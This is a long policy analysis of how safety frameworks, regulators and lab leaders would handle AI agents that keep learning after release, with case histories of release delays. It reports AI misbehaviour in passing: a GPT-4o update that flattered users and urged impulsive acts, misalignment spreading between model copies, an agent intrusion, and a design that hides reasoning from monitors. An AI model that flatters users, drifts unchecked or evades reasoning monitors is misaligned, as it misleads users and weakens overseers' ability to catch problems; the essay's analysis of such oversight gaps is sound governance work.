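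A lab that keeps a continual learning agent in-house therefore needs to assess how it changes there, but few labs have published such assessments. Redwood Research compared the safety documents for several recent models and found that only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos discussed misalignment spreading between copies during use. The documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Meta's Muse Spark did not. Anthropic's main reassurance was that Mythos wasn't good enough at careful planning to spread misalignment unnoticed. Redwood largely agrees, but expects that to stop being true soon. It also criticizes Anthropic for never referring back to this discussion in its overall assessment of the model's risk.

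### What the safety frameworks would require

Published safety frameworks are the most obvious formal restraint on labs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that regulation should focus on having developers write, publish and follow them. But a framework can restrain a continual learning agent only if it requires the developer to test the agent again after release.

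Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a trigger of this kind in its 2024 and 2025 versions. The company had to fully reassess a model after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in method, or six months' worth of further training and other improvements. Counting only raw computing power, a model that used 0.1% of its original training compute each day to keep learning would take 3,000 days to reach the fourfold increase. The six-month rule would require a reassessment much sooner, but still only after about 180 daily updates. Version 3.0, from February 2026, introduced risk reports every three to six months, so a single report might have to cover 90 to 180 versions of a model that updates daily.

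OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model if they mean that earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. One example is letting customers fine-tune the model. Switching on continual learning would very likely count, so OpenAI would have to assess the learner before launch. After that, the framework covers incremental updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability, so OpenAI would have to keep testing the model to detect such increases.

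Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, aimed to test models again after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The September 2025 version calls for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. This rule has the same gap as OpenAI's, because a model that learns every day might improve too little on any one day to trigger an assessment. To close the gap, Google would have to compare each version with the last one it fully assessed, not just with the previous day's.

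None of these versions requires a full set of tests before every small update. They also focus mostly on dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. An agent could gradually become more willing to deceive customers without gaining any such ability. OpenAI's wording suits this problem best, because an earlier report on safeguards could stop applying if the agent became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

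Each lab could close the gap by setting a limit on drift and pausing updates when the model reaches it. But labs can rewrite their own frameworks, so the frameworks restrain a lab only as much as its leaders want, unless someone else can overrule those leaders.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors, might help it resist pressure to release a continual learning agent early. The trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic shares directly, so they would not personally gain from releasing one early. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means its directors can balance profit against a public mission. This would make it harder for shareholders to challenge a decision to delay a profitable product.

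If Anthropic's managers wanted to sell a continual learning agent whose updates nobody could interpret, the trustees could object but could not directly veto the product. They could try to persuade the directors they had elected, who can overrule or replace the chief executive, and they could eventually replace those directors. Under the 2025 version of the scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to deploy a model that requires stronger safeguards, but they must tell the board and the trust first. The trustees would therefore have some warning, though perhaps not enough time to change the board.

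The trust is better suited to deciding whether Anthropic should sell learners at all than to supervising them day to day. If a board met every three months, a learner that updated daily would go through about 90 versions between meetings. The trust's power might not last either, because Anthropic's governing documents allow it to be amended.

OpenAI uses a more direct mechanism. In 2024 it said that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Because a continual learning agent keeps changing after launch, the committee would also need the power to stop its updates.

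### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates products that contain changing AI models, and it can keep them off the market. For example, a company that sells software for detecting bleeding in brain scans normally needs new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If the company had to apply every time it retrained the software, patients might wait months for an improvement.

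In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. For the brain-scan software, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the retrained version still detects at least 95% of bleeds in a test. Each version that passes could go to hospitals without another application. Teaching the software to look for tumours would fall outside the plan and require a new application.

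The FDA's 2024 guidance allows for updates that software makes automatically as well as those that people make. It also distinguishes changes that go to every hospital from changes that adapt a device to one hospital. In principle, a device could therefore keep learning in a clinic, but only in ways the FDA had approved.

By mid-2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, and only a small minority had one of these plans. Most have locked algorithms, which give the same result whenever they receive the same input. By the end of 2025 the agency had not announced that it had authorised any device that could update itself freely, and the law gives it no obvious way to do so. A company that wants to make a change outside its plan has to apply again.

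Daily updates would give faulty versions more chances to pass the tests by luck. Suppose a version of the brain-scan software detects only 93% of bleeds, below the required 95%. If the company tests it on 300 new scans that show bleeding, it has about a 10% chance of passing. That might be acceptable with one update a year. But if the company produced an equally faulty version every day and tested each on new scans, the chance that at least one would pass within 30 days would be about 96%. A plan for a daily learner would need larger tests or a higher pass mark.

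The FDA's approach is still the best working precedent because the agency approves a range of changes instead of one fixed version. That range is easier to define for a device with one job and a measurable right answer than for an agent that might do bookkeeping one day and write software the next. A lab could start with narrow jobs and apply for a wider range later, but no US agency has the power to require this.

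### Europe's rules on planned learning

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and must show this again if it substantially modifies the system. But if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

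A hiring tool could therefore update every day without a new assessment if it stayed within its documented plan. An update outside the plan would require a new assessment if it affected the tool's compliance with the Act. The provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its future training data. If the tool kept rejecting older applicants, training it on the people the company hired as examples of good employees could reinforce that bias. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months for many systems.

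Most coding and office agents would not count as high-risk systems under the Act. The models behind the most powerful ones would face separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, developers should also update a model's safety report when the model changes enough to undermine it. For their most capable models, they should normally update the report at least every six months, but an agent that learns daily could go through about 180 versions in that time.

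Wilf-Townsend identifies a deeper problem with thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model before release. Computing power is a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable if the model gains abilities in use. If every customer's copy develops separately, regulators could face at least as many models as there are users. Rules aimed at companies instead of models might work better, but they could fail to cover changes that happen after a company has finished its work. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators may end up monitoring individual copies or controlling how developers let models change. The FDA and the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems already take the second approach.

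### California lets the lab define a substantial change

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a "substantially modified" version of one. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

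A lab might decide that no single day's learning was substantial and publish no new report for a year, though the model could change a great deal in that time. Or it might publish a new report whenever the total change since the last one passed a limit. SB 53 leaves this choice largely to the lab, but the lab has to explain its method publicly and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

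SB 53 also covers learners that a lab never releases. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and send summaries of those assessments to the state, normally every three months. An internal learner that updated daily would produce about 90 versions between summaries.

How California interprets "substantially modified" could matter outside the state. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, largely copied the duties in recent state laws, including the duty to report on any substantially modified model.

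### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the process (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

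The accord calls for monitoring "during training and deployment", which suits a continual learning agent well because its training continues while people use it. But the accord neither requires a test before each update nor limits how far the agent can drift. A yearly audit of an agent that updates daily would examine only one version in 365.

The accord also includes no penalties and doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the text acknowledges that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. The White House has since given the companies until December 31 to hire auditors.

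### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, has revised it since July, but the July text shows how hard it is to apply a law about model versions to a model that keeps learning. That text requires a new public report when a developer deploys a substantially modified model. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as "enabling a new fine-tuning capability", that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Switching on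 continual learning would probably qualify, but the next day's update might not, because the developer would still be deploying the model in the same way. The regulator would have 180 days to write more precise criteria, which could cover changes that build up over many updates.

The July text applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it counts any later training by the developer towards that total. A model that started at 9 × 10^25 operations and used 10^23 a day to learn would reach the threshold after 100 days. A lab could therefore release a learner that the law didn't cover at first but did cover a few months later.

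The July version's best feature for agents that keep learning was its continuing oversight. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which could inspect their records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend a model's development, sale or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. An agent that learns daily could therefore be checked between versions, but only a risk that severe would justify stopping it.

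Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. If approval applied to one exact set of weights, it would effectively ban daily updates, because a model would be 30 updates past the reviewed version by the end of a 30-day review. If approval also covered the learning process, the regulator could approve a range of changes, as the FDA does. A lab that used its model only internally would not need release approval.

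The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and public deployment, and the models would have to meet government safety standards. The regulator would have to decide whether each daily update was a new deployment. If so, the evaluators would have to repeat their tests every day or automate most of them.

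SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, make companies set limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight. This comes close to a legal limit on drift, but an agent could become less honest without becoming more capable, so the limit would have to cover its behaviour too. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the sponsors are still seeking advice on the bill's text, so they have time to add this.

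The table compares how these rules would treat a model that changes every day.

| Rule | Would each daily update need a new check? | Does it cover a learner used only inside the lab? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | Yes, the test in the approved plan | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Not a new assessment, if the change was planned | Only for high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| AI Act, most powerful general models | No, but the code normally expects a report every six months | Lawyers disagree |
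| SB 53 | Only if the lab considers the change substantial | Yes, through regular risk summaries |
| White House accord | No | Yes, but voluntarily |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Probably not, unless the regulator's criteria say so | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Depends on what counts as a new model | Not through its approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act | Depends on what counts as a new deployment | Yes |

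A law can easily miss learning agents that labs use only internally. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate proposal, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, but it covers only systems they offer to others. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved a model OpenAI had not released (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

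Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed rules that would reach such models. His outline of November 30 includes compulsory risk assessments before internal deployment and independent evaluators with the same access as employees. It also includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). The wait makes sense for a frozen model, but a model that learns daily would never complete it if every update restarted the wait, and could change greatly before the wait ended if updates didn't.

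Congress has not passed any of these bills. Democrats take control in January and may find some Republican support, but Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Even if the SAFE AI Act became law, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, during which a model that updated daily would go through nearly 550 versions. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

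## What labs have done when safety and release conflicted

No federal law on the matter is in force, so an American lab that built a powerful continual learner would largely decide for itself whether to sell it. No frontier lab has publicly made that decision. The closest evidence is how labs acted when they had safety doubts about other models.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o for ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Training for these updates combines several reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy and safety. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and recent information.

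According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own. But OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal counts for a quarter of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.725 to 0.675. Raising its share to 40% makes the flattering answer win by 0.72 to 0.68, without anyone having to decide to reward flattery.

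OpenAI then ran automated tests of the new version's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it.

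OpenAI released the update without delay because the numbers were good, even though a few experts were uneasy about it. Its accounts don't name the people who made the decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the new version on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

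OpenAI later said that releasing the update had been the wrong call. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. In a later, longer account, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

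The first LessWrong commenter lost confidence in OpenAI because of this episode. The commenter didn't explain why, but the reason was probably that OpenAI sided with users who liked the product over its own experts, who had given a warning. A warning about a continual learner might be just as vague, and the product might be worth far more. The problem arose because OpenAI had trained the model on users' approval, and a continual learner might train on that approval every day.

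The episode can also be read more charitably, because the testers' warning was vague and nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that it was hurrying to beat a competitor. OpenAI also reversed the update within days and explained the mistake in detail. The episode is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's release process in April 2025 could miss a harmful change that users enjoyed, but weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do if it recognised a serious danger before launch.

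### How Anthropic held back Claude Mythos

The same commenter had more confidence in Anthropic because of private conversations and its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had already briefly delayed a model despite commercial pressure. In February 2025 its safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei, who was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, ordered further tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg's reporting. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision to wait painful.

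A much longer delay began a year later. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw early signs that the model would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use it widely, the company held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, which it had never done before. Staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

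On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not offer Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. In June, about 15 weeks after staff had started using Mythos, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

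Anthropic's leaders chose to withhold Mythos Preview even though the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it, according to a footnote in the model's *System Card* (2026). The same document concludes that catastrophic risks remained low. The decision is encouraging evidence about those leaders, but other leaders, or the same ones under more pressure, could have released the model without breaking the policy. The case therefore supports the commenter's confidence in the policy less than it seems to.

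According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by restricting Mythos, but he published no estimate of lost sales. By then, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The restriction had therefore given defenders a head start of about six months, and could not have given them much more.

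The restriction also applied mainly to outsiders. Anthropic's staff waited one day for the model, compared with 15 weeks for the public. Anthropic reports finding problems in its safety processes after staff had begun using it. An unauthorised group got access on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches.

### What OpenAI did with Astra

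OpenAI faced a similar choice over Astra, the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Astra scored perfectly on a public test of exploiting known flaws and found two previously unknown ones in an internal test. OpenAI delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build and test stronger protections, according to the news site Rediff. When it launched the model, it planned to limit the most advanced hacking features to vetted users at first. OpenAI gave no figure for what the delay cost.

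So OpenAI did hold a product back when it recognised a serious danger. The GPT-4o episode could not show whether it would. OpenAI had named this danger in its framework, could measure it with its tests, and knew what kind of protection to add.

A second dispute, over Astra's design, did not stop the launch. Reports suggested that Astra used "recurrent depth", a technique that moves some of a model's reasoning out of readable text and into internal calculations. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, called it "the single worst development for AI security and safety to date". He had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and said the investigation had relied heavily on reading the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the concerns rested on "confused reporting" and that the change was more limited than some people thought.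 He agreed that the ability to monitor written reasoning was fragile and getting worse, but said the reasons were unrelated to the design.

Outsiders can't settle that argument without more details from OpenAI. But a continual learner would raise both kinds of concern, because it might gain hacking skills, which a lab can test for, and it would store lessons in weights that nobody can read. Astra suggests that the concern about hacking is more likely to delay a launch.

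OpenAI also halted a rollout after launching the series, stopping GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. This is closer than the first delay to a decision about a continual learning agent, because the concern was what the model might do on its own initiative. OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2, a later model in the series, by the end of November, about two months after the halt.

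### Anthropic's delay before training

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted more time to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

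He described two other restrictions. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers for signs of hacking, weapons work and other abuse. It had also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei didn't say which launches the pause had delayed or how much revenue Anthropic had lost.

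Anthropic is spending money on safety and security during the six-week delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

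Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. An estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers some support for this. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, six weeks of work would improve performance on those tasks about as much as twelve weeks did the year before.

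However, delaying one training run doesn't stop a lab's other research. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a model to estimate that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 5–7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

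In Anthropic's other experiment, which may have a larger effect, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Safety work is exempt. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays add up because the wait applies to each new model, but researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

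These estimates depend on a speculative model of future progress, and they don't measure commercial cost. A delay that barely affects when dangerous AI arrives could still make a lab lose an important customer, or give a rival the best model on the market for a month.

The blog Tech Trenches doubts that the delay was much of a sacrifice for Anthropic. Outsiders never saw the original training schedule and won't see when training starts. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the documents for its stock market listing in October, and it released new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement to investors would be legally risky. A LessWrong commenter asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter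 thought that an employee would expose a fake pause.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, which suggests that a lab can announce a short delay without an immediate penalty from investors. The rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares.

### Why a careful lab might keep going

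Amodei (2026) doesn't think a lab always has to choose between safety and commercial success. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "race to the top", in which labs copy one another's good practices because those practices attract staff and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. The same pressure could discourage labs from releasing a continual learner carelessly, if good engineers refused to work for labs that did.

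But the strategy works best for a leading lab, so it gives a careful lab a reason to keep up. Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on LessWrong, defended this position with rough numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic gets there first and 60% when someone else does, dropping out lowers the odds of a good outcome. Suppose Anthropic has an even chance of being first. Staying in then gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, compared with 60% if it leaves. But these figures leave out Anthropic's effect on its rivals. If its presence made them hurry, and this cut their chance from 60% to 40%, staying in would give a 60% chance overall, the same as leaving.

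In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that its idea of "the top" is still far too low. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, writes that nobody should rely entirely on big technology companies to regulate themselves.

### Two older delays

Labs held back language models well before these cases. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay cost OpenAI little, since it was not yet selling models. GPT-2 turned out to be much less dangerous than the warnings suggested, and critics still cite it when a lab calls a new model too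 dangerous to release.

Google announced its chatbot model LaMDA in May 2021 but kept it from the general public. Google's managers worried that chatbots, which made things up and sometimes said offensive things, would damage the company's reputation. Two of the project's leading researchers left to found their own chatbot company. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. About ten weeks later, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, and opened it to the public in March 2023.

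Google had held back for about 22 months, far longer than in any of the recent cases, and for much the same selfish reasons that might lead a lab to keep a continual learner in-house. Chatbots still made things up in March 2023, but by then a competitor had shown how many people wanted one. Waiting also hurt Google, because ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot in the world while Google had nothing comparable to offer.

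### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Labs have since changed their safety frameworks to take competitors' behaviour into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

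Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under a comparable clause in Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policy, the company might lower its protections if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

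Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, went further by dropping the earlier promise to stop training more capable models if the required safeguards weren't ready. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must now publish a discussion of how the model changes the company's latest risk assessment, as it did for Mythos.

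These clauses are more honest than an absolute promise that a lab would abandon under pressure, and OpenAI's at least requires a public explanation. But they weaken the frameworks in the situation that matters for continual learning. Suppose three labs each have a learner they consider too risky to sell. If the least cautious lab releases its learner anyway, the second can cite that release as a reason to relax its own rules, and the third can then cite both. One defection could be enough to set off the others, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

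Some commitments have become stronger. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour by a model as a reason to block a launch. Its blocking tests had previously focused on misuse. Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators, including METR, work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI later agreed to do the same. Mowshowitz praises the idea but says neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets.

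Other promises are too vague to test. In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. On November 30 OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked all frontier labs to make the same commitment. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI's statement contained no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. A lab could make this commitment, release a continual learner and still argue that it had complied.

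### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Written commitments also depend on employees being willing to report problems. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

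The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A lab needs to stop employees from passing on secrets, and a safety researcher could break a reasonable rule with good intentions. But a company could also use a confidentiality rule to remove inconvenient people. The dismissals came 11 days after researchers' concerns had halted GPT-6.1 Astra, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two events are connected.

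Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make warnings rarer. In the GPT-4o case, every formal measure was favourable and only a few employees sensed a problem. An employee who sensed a problem with a continual learner would have little to show a manager except a few odd conversations. If employees think raising a doubt, or discussing it with an outside evaluator, could get them fired, some will keep quiet.

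### How far these cases apply to a learner

The table compares the delays. For models released in stages, the table gives the time until the public could use the full version or a close equivalent.

| Model | Main concern | Length of delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Fake news and spam | About nine months | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse |
| LaMDA (2021) | False and offensive answers | About 22 months | A competitor launched ChatGPT |
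| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Biological weapons | About a week | Tests were reassuring |
| GPT-4o update (2025) | Testers thought it felt slightly off | None | OpenAI withdrew the update after launch |
| Claude Mythos class (2026) | Hacking | About 15 weeks | Anthropic built stronger safeguards |
| Astra (2026) | Hacking | Several weeks, for parts of it | OpenAI built stronger protections |
| Anthropic's next model (2026) | Theft of weights, and alignment | At least six weeks, before training | Still in force in early December |

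In every case the lab's own leaders decided, and no regulator or court forced them to wait. Except for LaMDA, the long delays concerned misuse by outsiders, which the labs could address by adding filters or restricting access. None of the companies has published how much revenue it lost. The recent delays show that labs will give up weeks or months of sales over a specific danger, but not that a lab would hold back a product for years, which might be necessary if nobody could work out how to keep a continual learner's behaviour within bounds.

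Outsiders also see an unrepresentative sample of decisions. Suppose a lab faces 100 conflicts between safety and release, delays 20 of the releases and goes ahead with 80. It announces 15 of the delays, and five of the 80 releases go badly enough to make the news. The public would then know about 20 decisions, 15 of them cautious, and might conclude that the lab puts safety first 75% of the time, when it actually does so 20% of the time.

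Some of what the public knows about Anthropic's record comes from the company itself. Amodei mentioned the Mythos delay in a reply to a critic, in a list of nine decisions that he said had cost the company money. Nobody has compiled an equally detailed list of the times Anthropic's leaders overruled a warning, so the public record may overstate the company's caution. The record can also omit cautious decisions, because a lab that quietly abandons a dangerous product has little reason to tell anyone. If a lab has already decided not to release a continual learner, the public may not know.

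Even a complete record would describe decisions that labs make once per model. Anthropic's leaders could take 15 weeks over Mythos because the model didn't change while they built safeguards for it. A continual learning agent would keep changing, so the lab would have to approve how it learns rather than a fixed model, which none of these companies has publicly had to do.

Some of the safeguards would still work. A misuse classifier is separate from the model it guards, so it could keep blocking requests for attack code as the model changed. But classifiers are designed to detect particular abuses, and they probably wouldn't detect an agent becoming a little more flattering or careless each week. OpenAI missed a change of that kind even though it had only one new version to examine and experts spent significant time with it.

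If a lab restricted a continual learner to trusted partners, as Anthropic restricted Mythos, the learner would keep learning from their security work. Like the coding assistant in Barez's example, it might become better at hacking than it was when the lab restricted it.

A learner would also be harder to withdraw. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, and users lost only a version less than a week old. Rolling back a learner could erase months of learning for every customer. Many of those customers would be happy with their agents, just as the people in OpenAI's A/B test were happy with the flattering update. They would have a good commercial reason to ask the lab not to roll them back.
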